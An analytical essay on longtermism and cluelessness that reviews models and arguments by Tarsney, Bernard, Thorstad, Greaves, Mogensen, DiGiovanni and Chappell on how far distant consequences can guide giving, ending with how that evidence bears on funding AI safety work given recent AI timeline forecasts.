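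Friedman and colleagues also think that Tarsney handles this uncertainty in a way that favours longtermism. One of his calculations gives at least a one-in-a-billion chance to a future in which people settle other stars and computers around each star run the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy human lives at a time. As he says in a footnote, he has to assume that the less favourable possibilities have a combined expected value of at least zero. An equal chance of suffering on the same scale would cancel the gain. The calculation involving 47 doesn't need the simulated minds, but it still assumes that an ordinary star-settling civilisation would be good.

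Tarsney concludes that unpredictability is a serious but not fatal problem for longtermism. He also suspects that we should be longtermists about the next thousands or millions of years instead of billions. If r is 0.00001, for example, 99% of the grant's value arrives within the first million years.

### How much weight a distant forecast deserves

Webb's model applies to any forecast of an effect, whether or not the effect comes from a lasting state. He treats the forecast for year t, which he calls a signal, as the true effect plus a random error. Before seeing the signal, the person choosing has a prior, meaning a view of how large effects of this kind tend to be. In this model the prior is a bell curve centred on zero, so she thinks good and bad effects equally likely. Her best estimate after seeing the signal is

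signal × prior variance / (prior variance + noise),

where the noise is the variance of the error and grows with t. When the noise equals the prior variance, she should believe half of what the forecast tells her. When it is nine times as large, she should believe a tenth.

In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, Bernard put numbers to this. For the prior variance he used 0.054, the variance of the effects measured in his eight trials. For the noise he used the rate at which errors grew when he compared predictions of the same result, 0.0009 a year. The weight on a forecast for year t is therefore

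0.054 / (0.054 + 0.0009t).

The share of a predicted effect that we should count on falls to half after about 60 years. It falls to 10% when the noise reaches 9 × 0.054 = 0.486, which takes 0.486/0.0009 = 540 years, or 561 with Bernard's unrounded figures. If a forecaster predicts that a programme will do 100 units of good in 2587, we should count on about 10.

Rethink Priorities repeated the calculation with other rates of growth.

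| Assumption about noise | Years until the weight falls to 10% | Years until it falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate, same results compared | 561 | 6,168 |
| Top of its 95% interval | 158 | 1,735 |
| Central estimate, different results compared | 187 | 2,047 |
| Top of its 95% interval | 84 | 923 |
| Central estimate, but noise speeds up (t to the power 3/2) | 68 | 337 |
| Central estimate, but noise slows down (t to the power 2/3) | 13,276 | 484,318 |

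The results range from 68 to 13,276 years. Both extremes come from powers that Bernard chose to see their effect, because his data were too sparse to estimate a power.

The power matters even more for the total. Suppose a forecast promises one unit of good every year. With noise growing in a straight line, the amount we should count over T years is about

62 × ln(1 + T/62).

This total has no upper limit, but it rises very slowly. A century of the benefit counts for about 60 units, a thousand years for 180, a million years for 600 and a billion years for 1,030. A project that appears to do 100 units of good a year for ten years and none afterwards counts for about 930, nearly as much as one that appears to do one unit a year for a billion years. If the noise speeds up as in the table, an everlasting benefit counts for only about 38 units. If the noise slows down, a billion years count for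 about 185,000.

A steady benefit doesn't win merely by lasting a very long time, but a growing one might. In the space version of Tarsney's model, the yearly value rises with the cube of time, while the weight on a forecast eventually falls only in proportion to time, so the discounted value would keep increasing. The model's exponential term stops that increase. With r at 0.000135, a difference has an 87% chance of surviving a thousand years, while Bernard's central weight at that distance is 6%. At 100,000 years, the chance of survival is about one in 700,000, which is lower than the weight of about one in 1,600. The two figures aren't interchangeable, because one is the chance that an effect still exists and the other is how far to believe a forecast of its size.

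### When shrinking a forecast changes its sign

A weight between 0 and 1 can shrink a positive forecast but cannot make it negative. If the prior is centred on zero, someone who thinks her action will do good in the year 3000 should therefore continue to think so, however noisy the forecast is. The model implies only that she should care less about that year.

The total over all years can still change sign, because shrinkage reduces distant effects more than near ones. Suppose a project appears to do 20 units of harm a year for ten years and then one unit of good a year for the next 990. At face value, it does 790 units more good than harm. With Bernard's central weights, the harm counts for about 186 units and the good for about 167, so the total is slightly negative.

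The estimate also depends on where the prior is centred. If most projects of some kind do a little harm, the prior should be centred below zero, and a weak positive forecast may not raise the estimate above zero. Bernard chose zero partly because most social programmes turn out to have little effect, and partly because good and bad effects seem equally likely when we know nothing about a project. He notes that someone choosing among projects that others have already screened might reasonably centre the prior higher.

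### Is the extrapolation worth anything?

Bernard calls it "heroic" to assume that noise keeps growing at the same rate forever. His longest trial lasted 20 years, so the 561-year figure extrapolates to 28 times that length, and the 1% figure to 300 times. He left out the lower ends of his intervals because they are negative, which would mean that forecasts improve with distance, and he doubts that they do. But his data are also compatible with a rate of zero, at which the weight would never fall, so the full range of answers has no upper limit.

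The prior variance is as uncertain as the noise. Rethink Priorities kept it the same for every year. But an action's effects might become larger as well as harder to foresee, and if the prior variance grew in proportion to the noise, the weight would stay constant. In a comment on the report, Vasco Grilo argues that the prior variance should fall over time. Without further information, he would expect his actions to make much less difference in ten million years than in ten. He suspects that the weight could easily drop to 10% within a century, which would happen if the prior variance halved about every 40 years. Bernard replied that it would be useful to work out what the prior should be, though he was unsure how much depended on it.

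Grilo's assumption is sensible for a cash grant, whose effects probably fade as other things happen to the family. But Grilo builds the fading into the prior instead of inferring it from the data. The assumption seems wrong for an action that prevents extinction, because the gap between the world with that action and the world without it could widen for as long as the surviving population grew.

The model also assumes that forecasts are right on average, which nobody can check for the year 2500. If forecasters overstate the benefits tenfold, a weight of 10% is still ten times too high, because the weight corrects for random error and not for optimism. The model may also count the prior twice, since a forecast of existential risk usually rests on the forecaster's judgement, which her prior has already shaped.

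Bernard accepts that many people would prefer a model like Tarsney's for existential risk, where the aim is to reach a stable state. He doesn't use one because its parameters would be much harder to estimate from data. He thinks his own model still applies, since lowering the chance of extinction also produces a stream of expected value. But we can learn very little about how wrong people are about human extinction from their errors in predicting the effect of deworming on income.

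### How many decisions this affects

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad asks how often effects on the far future should determine which option we choose. He counts a decision only if the best option's expected long-term benefits are larger than the short-term effects of any option. He thinks such decisions are much rarer than longtermists suppose.

Thorstad argues that most actions have very little chance of a large lasting effect, citing the Japanese and Vietnamese districts that recovered from wartime bombing. An action that might have such an effect could usually do either good or harm. The Roman sack of Carthage changed the course of Western history, but even now it is hard to say whether for better or worse. Because there is so little evidence, Thorstad thinks we should stay close to a prior that treats good and harm as equally likely, and most of the expected value then cancels.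 He uses the same shrinkage formula as Bernard. Finally, people can only choose options they know about. Treating seventeen particular children for blindness on particular days might greatly improve the world's future, but a donor with $5,000 has no way to find those children and must choose among the charities she has heard of.

Under the formula, a weak forecast of a steady benefit deserves little weight, but a large enough benefit can still exceed anything available in the short term, even with that little weight. Thorstad therefore also has to argue that the benefits are not that large, which he does on the grounds that lasting effects are rare.

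Thorstad allows an exception for asteroids, because astronomers can predict orbits far ahead and extinction would be permanent. The Space Guard Survey has found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, at a cost of $70 million. Thorstad supposes that such an asteroid strikes once in 6,000 centuries, that an undetected strike has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping us out, and that at least 10¹³ people are still to come. He puts the cost at $7 for each future life saved, but his inputs give about 1,700 lives saved (10¹³ × 1/6,000 × 10⁻⁶), or $42,000 each, even if people could stop every asteroid they detected. The best health charities save a life for several thousand dollars. With 10¹⁴ future people, the survey would be roughly as cost-effective as those charities, and with the larger estimates that some longtermists use, it would be far more cost-effective. So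 even in the case with the best evidence about the risk, the conclusion depends on a guess about how many people will ever live.

In a forum discussion, *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, one participant argues that a single good option is enough to bring every decision about where to donate within longtermism's scope, even though the long-run effects of most other options wash out. Anyone deciding where to give a dollar can give it to a group that works on asteroid monitoring, and Greaves and MacAskill argue that this does more good in the long run than the best health charity does in the short run.

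This is logically correct. Other participants reply that asteroid monitoring may already have the money it needs. The survey's success supports them, since only about 5% of the large asteroids are left to find. They also object that longtermists mostly spend their money on other risks, for which the evidence is much weaker. A defence of asteroid monitoring doesn't help a donor who wants to fund something else, or help with the many decisions that aren't about where to send money.

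Thorstad argues that preventing one existential catastrophe achieves little if existential risks are high, because another will probably follow, and that it is hard to find a catastrophe to prevent if they are low. Tarsney's model supports the first point. A risk of 20% per century makes r about 0.002, and his million-dollar grant is then worth less than one QALY, even with space settlement. One participant in the forum discussion goes further, suggesting that the easiest way to avoid extinction in a given year is to postpone it to the next.

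Longtermists can answer that today's high risk may be temporary. If humanity gets through a few dangerous centuries and then becomes much safer, r could be tiny after a thousand years. Tarsney finds this plausible but speculative. Spreading to other stars would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but not so clearly from engineered diseases or hostile AI. He adds that hardly anyone a hundred years ago could have imagined the risks that worry us most today, so solving the ones we know about is only weak evidence that total risk will fall.

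## Whether unpredictable effects cancel out or leave the sign unknown

Tarsney's model assumes we know the sign of a grant's effect. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people can't know whether the total consequences of most things they do are good or bad. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* summarizes his argument as follows. Actions that change who is born plausibly have massive consequences that nobody can foresee. Many of the most important things people do directly change who is born, and many trivial things do so indirectly. So for a very large number of actions, the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total. Lenman concluded that consequentialism, the view that consequences alone make actions right or wrong, can't guide us.

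In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) gives the example of helping an old lady across the road on your way home. Both of you will then be in slightly different places for the rest of the day, and you will delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and her descendants do is then partly a result of your help. Greaves adds that these unpredictable effects are a problem for almost everyone, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

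Greaves rejects Moore's conjecture that the effects of an action fade over time, since the number of people whose existence depends on it grows with each generation. She also denies that the good and bad effects will actually cancel out. Suppose an action has one foreseeable benefit, worth 1, and a million independent unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. The total of the unforeseeable effects has a standard deviation of 1,000, and the chance that they cancel exactly is about 1 in 1,250. The chance that the action does more good than harm overall is 50.04%. Greaves accepts that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one action will actually turn out better than another.

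### Cancelling in the expected value

Her reply to Lenman is that unforeseeable effects can cancel in the *expected* value even though they don't cancel in fact. Suppose that helping the old lady might lead to a future worth *x* while walking on leads to one worth *y*, or the other way round. If you have no more reason to expect one than the other, you should give each the same probability, *q*. Together they change the difference in expected value between helping and walking on by

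q(x − y) + q(y − x) = 0.

Only the foreseeable benefit is left, so you should help her.

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) retells a priest's story that a boy called Johann Kühberger saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, the rescue had terrible consequences. But Kühberger had no reason to think that the boy was more likely to start a war than to prevent one, so saving him still had a positive expected value.

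Lenman objected that this kind of reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can contradict itself. If you know only that a book's cover has a single colour, you could give red a probability of one half, because the cover is either red or not red, or one tenth, because red is one of ten colours you listed. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, agrees that we can't defend the principle independently, but argues that all practical reasoning would collapse without it.

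Greaves thinks some restricted version must be true, even if nobody has found the right restriction. She points out that doctors need a starting assumption of this kind to draw conclusions from medical trials. The comparison gives her only weak support, because a large trial gives much the same answer under any reasonable starting assumption, while we have no data at all on how crossing a road affects the 22nd century. Her example of a coin you know nothing about is better. Someone who is 90% sure that it will land heads, and admits to having no reason for this, is making a mistake, and the same is true of someone who is 90% sure that helping an old lady across the road will lead to a dictator's rise.

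### A probable good outcome and a positive expected value

As forecasts get worse, we lose grounds for saying that an action will probably turn out well much sooner than we lose grounds for saying that it is worth doing in expectation. Suppose an action's expected effect is +1 and its unpredictable effects follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10. The chance of a good outcome is only about 54%, but the expected value is still +1. Doing nothing isn't safer, because its consequences are just as unpredictable.

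If a thousand people each take such an action and their luck is independent, the chance that they do good overall is over 99.9%. *Clues for Consequentialists* (Burch-Brown 2014), a reply to Lenman, also appeals to statistics, arguing that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences even though we can't foresee most of the consequences of any one action. But luck averages out only if it is independent. If a thousand donors all save children's lives and population growth turns out to be harmful, they will all have been unlucky for the same reason.

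The claim about expected value could also be wrong, for three reasons. First, the estimate of +1 may be biased. If estimates for projects of this kind are too high by 3 on average, the donor should expect −2. Forecasters tend to overestimate what programmes achieve in trials, which is some reason to worry about this bias.

The estimate may also leave out a consequence that nobody has thought of. In the 1930s, companies began to replace the poisonous gases in refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons, which seemed far safer. Nobody weighing up the change could have listed damage to the ozone layer, because scientists discovered that danger only in the 1970s. If a project worth +1 also has a chance *q* of causing harm worth 40, its expected value is

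1 − 40q,

which is negative if *q* is above 2.5%.

Finally, the donor may know about the possible harm but have no good way to put a number on *q*. If her evidence fits any value between 1% and 5%, the expected value could be anything from +0.6 to −1.

### When the reasons conflict

Greaves calls cases like helping the old lady "simple" cluelessness, because for every story in which helping her leads to a disaster, there is an equally plausible story in which walking on does. In "complex" cluelessness, we have some reasons to think that one action's unforeseen consequences will tend to be much better than another's, other reasons to think that they will tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.

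Greaves's main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators count the children's deaths that the nets prevent. But saving children also affects the size of the population, and Mogensen shows that even the direction of this effect is unclear. Parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer of them. Many studies find that this offsets the lives saved, while others find that it doesn't fully offset them. The Gates Foundation holds that saving children's lives makes the population smaller. It is also unclear whether a larger or smaller population would be better. More people put more strain on the natural world, but larger populations have historically produced more inventions. Greaves also mentions a worry that foreign charities weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves.

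The donor isn't entitled to assume that these considerations balance exactly, because an argument about inventions isn't the mirror image of an argument about wildlife. Someone who thinks two options are exactly equal should prefer whichever one becomes a dollar cheaper. But few people who are torn about the effects of population growth would feel that a one-dollar discount on bednets settled the matter.

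The line between the two kinds of case isn't sharp. Helping an old lady might slightly lengthen her life, and longer lives affect pensions, hospitals and inheritances in systematic ways. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails, which would leave even the simple cases in doubt. That seems too strong. The children conceived that day might each change history, but nobody has a reason to think that helping the old lady makes their effect better or worse. The effects on pensions and hospitals are systematic but small.

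Greaves herself isn't sure how serious complex cluelessness is. People face conflicting reasons with no obvious way to weigh them when they choose a job, decide whether to have children or vote on going to war. Most use their judgement and don't feel paralysed. She suggests that donors who do feel paralysed may be making too much of an ordinary difficulty, or that their discomfort has some other source.

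### Probabilities with a range

Many philosophers think that someone with conflicting evidence should have an *imprecise credence*, a belief represented by a range of probabilities instead of a single number. This differs from being unsure which number is right. A donor who thinks that every value of *q* between 1% and 5% is equally likely can average them to 3%, which gives the project an expected value of −0.2, so she should turn it down. A donor with an imprecise credence doesn't take the average, because she sees no reason to weight the values equally or in any other way. *Should you go with your best guess?* identifies "suspension of judgment" as the distinguishing feature of such a belief.

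She then needs a rule for choosing between options when she has a range of probabilities. Under the *maximality rule*, she should prefer one option to another only if it has a higher expected value on every probability in her range. A project whose expected value could be anywhere from +0.6 to −1 is neither better nor worse than doing nothing, so she may choose either.

Mogensen uses this rule to compare the Against Malaria Foundation with Make-A-Wish, an American charity that arranges treats for seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. In 2018 GiveWell estimated that the malaria charity saved a young child's life for about $4,500. His argument has five steps.

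1. All the consequences of a donation matter, however distant they are.
2. Nearly all of the difference in expected value between two donations comes from their effects on the very long run.
3. Our evidence about those effects is so thin and conflicting that a rational donor will have imprecise credences about them.
4. Her range is wide enough to include some probabilities on which Make-A-Wish does more good.
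5. Under the maximality rule, she therefore doesn't have to prefer the malaria charity.

She doesn't have to prefer Make-A-Wish either. Some arithmetic shows why step 4 is plausible. If ten trillion people are still to come, changing the chance of extinction by one in ten trillion is worth one life in expectation, as much as the donation saves directly. For the direct benefit to decide her choice, she would have to know the effect of a thousand bednets on extinction risk more precisely than that.

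Mogensen admits he can't prove step 4, because nobody has a good theory of how wide a range should be for given evidence. He relies on the intuition that our ignorance is very deep. He is inclined to believe the usual verdict in favour of the malaria charity, but can't find a decision theory that supports it without understating our uncertainty.

The maximality rule can allow someone to turn down a sure gain. In an example by the philosopher Adam Elga, someone is offered two bets in succession. One wins $15 if it doesn't rain and loses $10 if it does, and the other wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. But if her probability of rain runs from 10% to 80%, each bet taken alone has a negative expected value for some probabilities in that range, so the rule allows her to refuse both. Mogensen accepts that this counts against the rule but thinks the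 alternatives are no better overall. One of them requires people to judge every option by its worst expected value, which is far too pessimistic.

A single extreme probability can also change the rule's answer when all the others agree. If 999 of the thousand probabilities in a range favour the malaria charity and one favours Make-A-Wish, the rule gives the same answer as if they were split 500 to 500. Vinding objects in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* that an arbitrary boundary may determine whether an extreme value is in the range at all. He prefers to say that one option is better justified to some degree. This is attractive, but counting the probabilities on each side amounts to giving them weights, and *A note against the maximality rule* points out that anyone with such weights has a precise probability again.

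### Consequences nobody has thought of

Mogensen's donor can at least list the considerations that trouble her. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) identifies the main problem as *unawareness*. We haven't thought of some consequences at all, just as no one in the 1930s foresaw damage to the ozone layer, and we have thought of others only in outline. For example, "Humanity survives for another million years" describes a vast number of futures, some wonderful and some terrible, and we can't value it without deciding how much weight to give each kind.

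DiGiovanni's 2026 summary, *Cluelessness*, reduces the argument to three premises. First, to prefer an action because of its total consequences, we need grounds for expecting that an ideal reasoner, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value. Second, we have no such grounds if our understanding of the consequences is vague enough. Third, our understanding is that vague for every pair of actions. It follows from these premises that concern for the total consequences gives us no reason to prefer any action to any other.

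He rejects the suggestion that consequences we haven't thought of cancel out like the effects of helping the old lady. He argues that discovering a new consequence would change what we expect of those still undiscovered, which would break the balance. But this doesn't show that there is no balance now. For example, a coin may be bent, with a bend towards heads exactly as likely as one towards tails. If it lands heads, we should think heads more likely on the next toss, but before the first toss our probability of heads should still be 50%.

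DiGiovanni's stronger argument is that we have already discovered some of the relevant considerations. People trying to improve the world have repeatedly found ones that reversed their earlier conclusions, and those they noticed may be unrepresentative, for instance because they noticed the ones that interested them. One reader replied that if we know our estimates are biased, we should correct them. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence points in several directions and that the right overall correction is unclear.

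DiGiovanni doesn't think that unawareness ruins every decision. In his view, we can trust our intuitions if we understand well how an action works and have a record of success in similar situations. A doctor treating an infection meets both conditions if she is concerned only with the effects on her patient. DiGiovanni thinks that nobody meets either condition for the total consequences of an action. This explains the difference between medicine and longtermism, but it doesn't establish how much understanding is enough. Someone who knows a little about the total consequences could reasonably set a lower threshold than he does.

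### In defence of best guesses

Greaves and MacAskill answer that unawareness threatens expected value no more than ordinary uncertainty does, since in both cases we lack information but can still weigh the possibilities. This works if there is a record of past surprises. An insurance company, for example, can set money aside for kinds of claim nobody has thought of yet, because it knows how often unexpected claims have come in and what they cost. But no such record exists for effects over a thousand years.

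Their reliance on persistent states helps more. If an action's main effect is to prevent extinction, its sign depends mostly on whether it lowers the risk and whether the future is worth having, rather than on many separate effects. Both questions can still be hard to answer. For example, technology for pushing an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

They also suggest paying for research into which longtermist projects work. Someone who maximises expected value and will make the decision herself can't expect to do worse by first learning more at no cost. But a donor usually pays for knowledge that other people will use, perhaps for purposes she would dislike. DiGiovanni argues that leaving decisions to better-informed people in the future faces the same problem of unawareness as acting now.

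Other critics defend precise probabilities. DiGiovanni quotes Gregory Lewis and Carl Shulman, who both think people make better decisions with precise best guesses than with ranges. Lewis adds that forecasters beat chance on hard geopolitical questions, so similar thinking should give us better-than-nothing guesses about which actions are good. If the good and bad outcomes are equally large, someone who guesses the sign correctly only 51% of the time still gains 2% of the stakes on average, which could be enormous.

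We can't tell whether our guesses about an action's total consequences are right 51% or 49% of the time. Researchers would need to score about 10,000 independent guesses to distinguish a 51% success rate from pure guessing, and nobody has ever scored one. Geopolitical forecasters answer questions that someone else has defined, about events that will soon happen or not, so their success is only weak evidence that they could judge consequences they have not imagined. But someone who already thinks that a rational person must have precise probabilities could reasonably use that evidence to favor 51% over 49%.

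The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) argues in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* that DiGiovanni confuses whether our evidence supports one probability better than the rest with whether we have a procedure for finding that probability. Chappell is right that the lack of a procedure doesn't prove that there is no right answer, but a donor still has to find it. He also distinguishes difficulty from cluelessness. He often has no idea what would be best, but he thinks it is a much stronger claim that nobody could ever form a reasonable view, however carefully they investigated. DiGiovanni doesn't go quite that far, since he thinks we might be able to compare some actions if we had far more evidence.

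Chappell is more confident that starting a nuclear war would be a bad idea than that all three of DiGiovanni's premises are true. A reader asked why anyone should trust this judgement over that of an equally thoughtful person who expected the survivors to build a more peaceful world. Chappell replied that every argument ultimately rests on judgements someone could dispute, including the judgement that the future will resemble the past. He argued that if we suspended belief whenever such a dispute was possible, we would believe almost nothing.

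He instead proposes the principle that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good effects in the long run. Saving lives and giving people more control over them should, on average, lead to further good. If so, the principle favours ordinary good deeds and resolves the deadlock in most cases. But visible effects often conflict as well. The same reader pointed out that people whose lives are saved go on to eat farmed animals, which matters a lot to anyone who counts the animals' suffering.

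Chappell also borrows an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. You like two holidays in such different ways that you can't rank them, even if someone adds $20 to one of them. The tickets are in two closed bags, one in each, and you don't know which bag holds which ticket. If one bag also contains $20, you should obviously take that bag, although you know you won't be able to rank the holidays once you look inside. So an option can be the better bet even when a fully informed person would not prefer it. This is a good objection to DiGiovanni's first premise, but it helps the bednet donor less, because each ticket is equally likely to be in either bag. That symmetry makes choosing a bag more like helping the old lady than like judging the effects of population growth.

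### Near-term charity has the same problem

Some critics think these arguments prove too much, because they would undermine giving to the poor as well as work on the far future. Mogensen accepts this, and his main example is a health charity. A sceptic therefore can't use cluelessness to argue for bednets *instead* of longtermist work, since bednets have long-run effects too. But this doesn't strengthen the case for longtermist work, and Mogensen doubts that an impartial donor would be obliged to support projects aimed at the far future, because we lack good evidence that they achieve their aims.

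A donor who is clueless about some consequences can ignore them and choose on the basis of the rest. DiGiovanni says this would arguably favour near-term causes, because we can measure their early benefits. But he thinks the way we sort effects into those we can weigh and those we can't is arbitrary. For example, bednets have a clear effect on child deaths and an unclear effect on population, and their effect on "human welfare this century" includes both.

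*A case for ignoring unawareness* considers the practical reply that we lose nothing by assuming the argument is wrong, because if it is right, we have no good reason to choose any action over another. This reply works only for someone who cares only about total consequences. As DiGiovanni points out, people also have reasons to be honest and compassionate. If total consequences favour neither option, we should act on those reasons, which may favour helping a neighbour over funding research on extinction.

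### What forecasting data could settle

Some of these disputes are about facts. Demographers could find out whether bednets make populations larger or smaller. Historians could take a set of projects from 1900, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and check whether those with good early results also did more good a century later. This would test Chappell's principle over 100 years, though not over 10,000. DiGiovanni suggests comparing forecasting methods in fields that differ in how often discoveries have reversed earlier conclusions, to see which methods still work when such reversals are common.

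No amount of forecasting data would settle other disputes, such as whether to refuse both of Elga's bets, whether to act on a best guess when the evidence supports a range, or whether to count consequences that we can't weigh. Nor would it settle whether a larger population is better, which depends partly on the value of creating new people.

Better evidence can sometimes make the choice of rule irrelevant. If it narrowed the estimated chance of harm in the earlier example from 1–5% to 1–2%, the project's expected value would lie between +0.2 and +0.6. A donor who uses her best guess and a donor who follows the maximality rule would then both support it. For effects a thousand years away, nobody knows how to collect the evidence that would narrow the range, so the two donors may keep disagreeing even if they have read the same studies.

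## The evidence applied to AI safety work

Many longtermists give their money or careers to AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to stop AI systems from causing catastrophes. Much of it is *alignment* research, which is research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. The claim to test is that a given piece of this work makes the long-run future better in expectation, and that we can know this now. This claim is much stronger than the claim that AI is dangerous, because someone can believe that AI may well kill everyone and still not know whether a particular grant makes that more or less likely.

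The claim holds only if the work changes how companies build AI, the change affects how the arrival of very capable AI goes, and how it goes affects the centuries that follow. Different evidence bears on each step.

| Step | Time ahead | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From the work to how companies build AI | Months to a few years | Experiments on AI systems, and the history of which methods companies adopted |
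| From how companies build AI to how its arrival goes | Perhaps one to ten years | Forecasts of AI progress, and accidents with weaker systems |
| From the arrival to the long run | Centuries or more | Studies of persistence, mathematical models and moral argument |

Researchers can study how a method changes an AI system better than economists can study most aid programmes, because they can train two copies of a model, one with the method and one without, and compare them within weeks. But they can't rerun the industry's history to find out whether a competitor would have come up with the same method a year later. Very capable AI will also arrive only once, so nobody will have a comparison group for it.

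A mistake about the direction of one step reverses the sign of the whole, unless a mistake about another step reverses it back. Suppose a donor is 90% sure that her grant will make AI systems more obedient, 70% sure that more obedient systems make a catastrophe less likely, and 80% sure that avoiding the catastrophe is good for the long run. If her possible mistakes are independent, the probability that the grant does good overall is

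½ × [1 + (2 × 0.9 − 1)(2 × 0.7 − 1)(2 × 0.8 − 1)] ≈ 0.60.

If the good and bad outcomes are equally large, the expected value of her work is about a fifth of the stakes, which may still be a great deal. But if she is 50% sure that avoiding the catastrophe is good for the long run, the probability that her work has good long-run effects is also 50%, however much she knows about AI. The formula undervalues work that is more likely to fail than to backfire, since a method that nobody uses does little harm.

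### The case from short timelines

Defenders of AI safety work have a good answer to much of the evidence on long-range forecasting. If the events that determine how AI turns out are only a few years away, forecasts have to reach only that far, because a persistent state such as extinction would make the difference last. A small group that used AI to seize power might also keep it for a very long time, because it would no longer depend on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders.

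The newest forecasts put these events very close. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the November forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a research group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress down. The term roughly means that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A year earlier, the project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds of AI that good by about 2030, and Eli Lifland gave even odds by 2035, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

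If the new dates are right, a grant made today may have to take effect within a year or two, a period over which Tetlock's experts did better than chance. A nullifying event would have little time to cancel the grant's effect before it mattered. Some forecasts about AI have also held up over longer periods. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an essay about the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says it reads like a slightly garbled but "basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed.

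### Near events can still be hard to predict

An event can be close and still be unpredictable. Kokotajlo and Lifland study AI progress professionally, and even their own forecasts have been hard to predict. Kokotajlo's date for even odds was roughly 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of that year, 2027 from late 2022, and 2030 again in November 2025.

Their views also changed a lot during 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, they moved their forecast dates much earlier. Their main reason was a report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The report estimated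 that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. Even under the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model, the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

One surprise doesn't discredit a model, since events with a 4% chance happen one time in 25. METR's estimate was also rough, and its staff wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. These forecasters weren't unusually bad either, because almost everyone underestimated recent AI progress (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). But a donor who relies on the new dates should expect them to change again.

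All of these are state forecasts. A donor can't learn from a date for superhuman AI what her grant will change, and if the date is early, her grant may come too late to change anything. For example, a scholarship for a five-year doctorate in AI safety is worth much less if the decisive events happen in 2027.

Estimates of existential risk from AI depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of this risk differed by a factor of almost a million between versions of the question. They gave much lower estimates when they first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. The survey found that wording substantially affected AI researchers' answers too, though specialists may be less easily swayed.

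### Disagreement about what capable AI would do

People who agree on when very capable AI will arrive may still disagree about what happens next. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and several other groups to forecast the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most intellectual and physical tasks. The economists also estimated the probability of each scenario, which let the researchers split the total variance of the forecasts into four parts.

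| Source of the variance in economists' forecasts | Economic growth, 2030 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy in a given AI scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the economy in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

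Nearly all the disagreement between economists was about how the economy would respond to a given level of AI, and this disagreement made up a much larger share of the variance in labour force forecasts for 2050 than for 2030. Economists were also less certain about a world with very capable AI. Their 80% range for yearly growth in 2050 after rapid AI progress was 1% to 7%, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

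The table slightly understates how much the pace of AI matters, because some of the disagreement in its second row is about growth in general rather than AI. The typical economist also expected growth in 2030 to be 2% after slow AI progress and 3.3% after rapid progress, and these forecasts are so close that disagreement about the pace can't add much variance. Other forecasters expect far more from AI. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) notes that published estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1% to 30%. Disagreement about the pace of AI would matter much more to people who take the high figure seriously, but such a wide range also shows disagreement about AI's effects.

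The same study shows that people can predict an effect without agreeing that it is good. Of the six policies Karger and colleagues asked about, economists expected a government job guarantee to raise labour force participation the most. Only 13.7% of the economists supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public. Those who did not support it may have had good reasons, such as its cost, but they had to weigh those reasons against the effect they expected.

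Judging what is better over centuries is harder. Almost everyone prefers a future in which people survive and govern themselves to either extinction or permanent dictatorship, so a project that clearly made both less likely would be good on nearly any view. But a project may reduce one risk and increase the other. AI systems that reliably obey their owners are less likely to turn on humanity, but they are also more useful to an owner who wants to be a dictator. If a project lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point and raises the chance of permanent dictatorship by one point, whether it does more good than harm depends on which outcome is worse.

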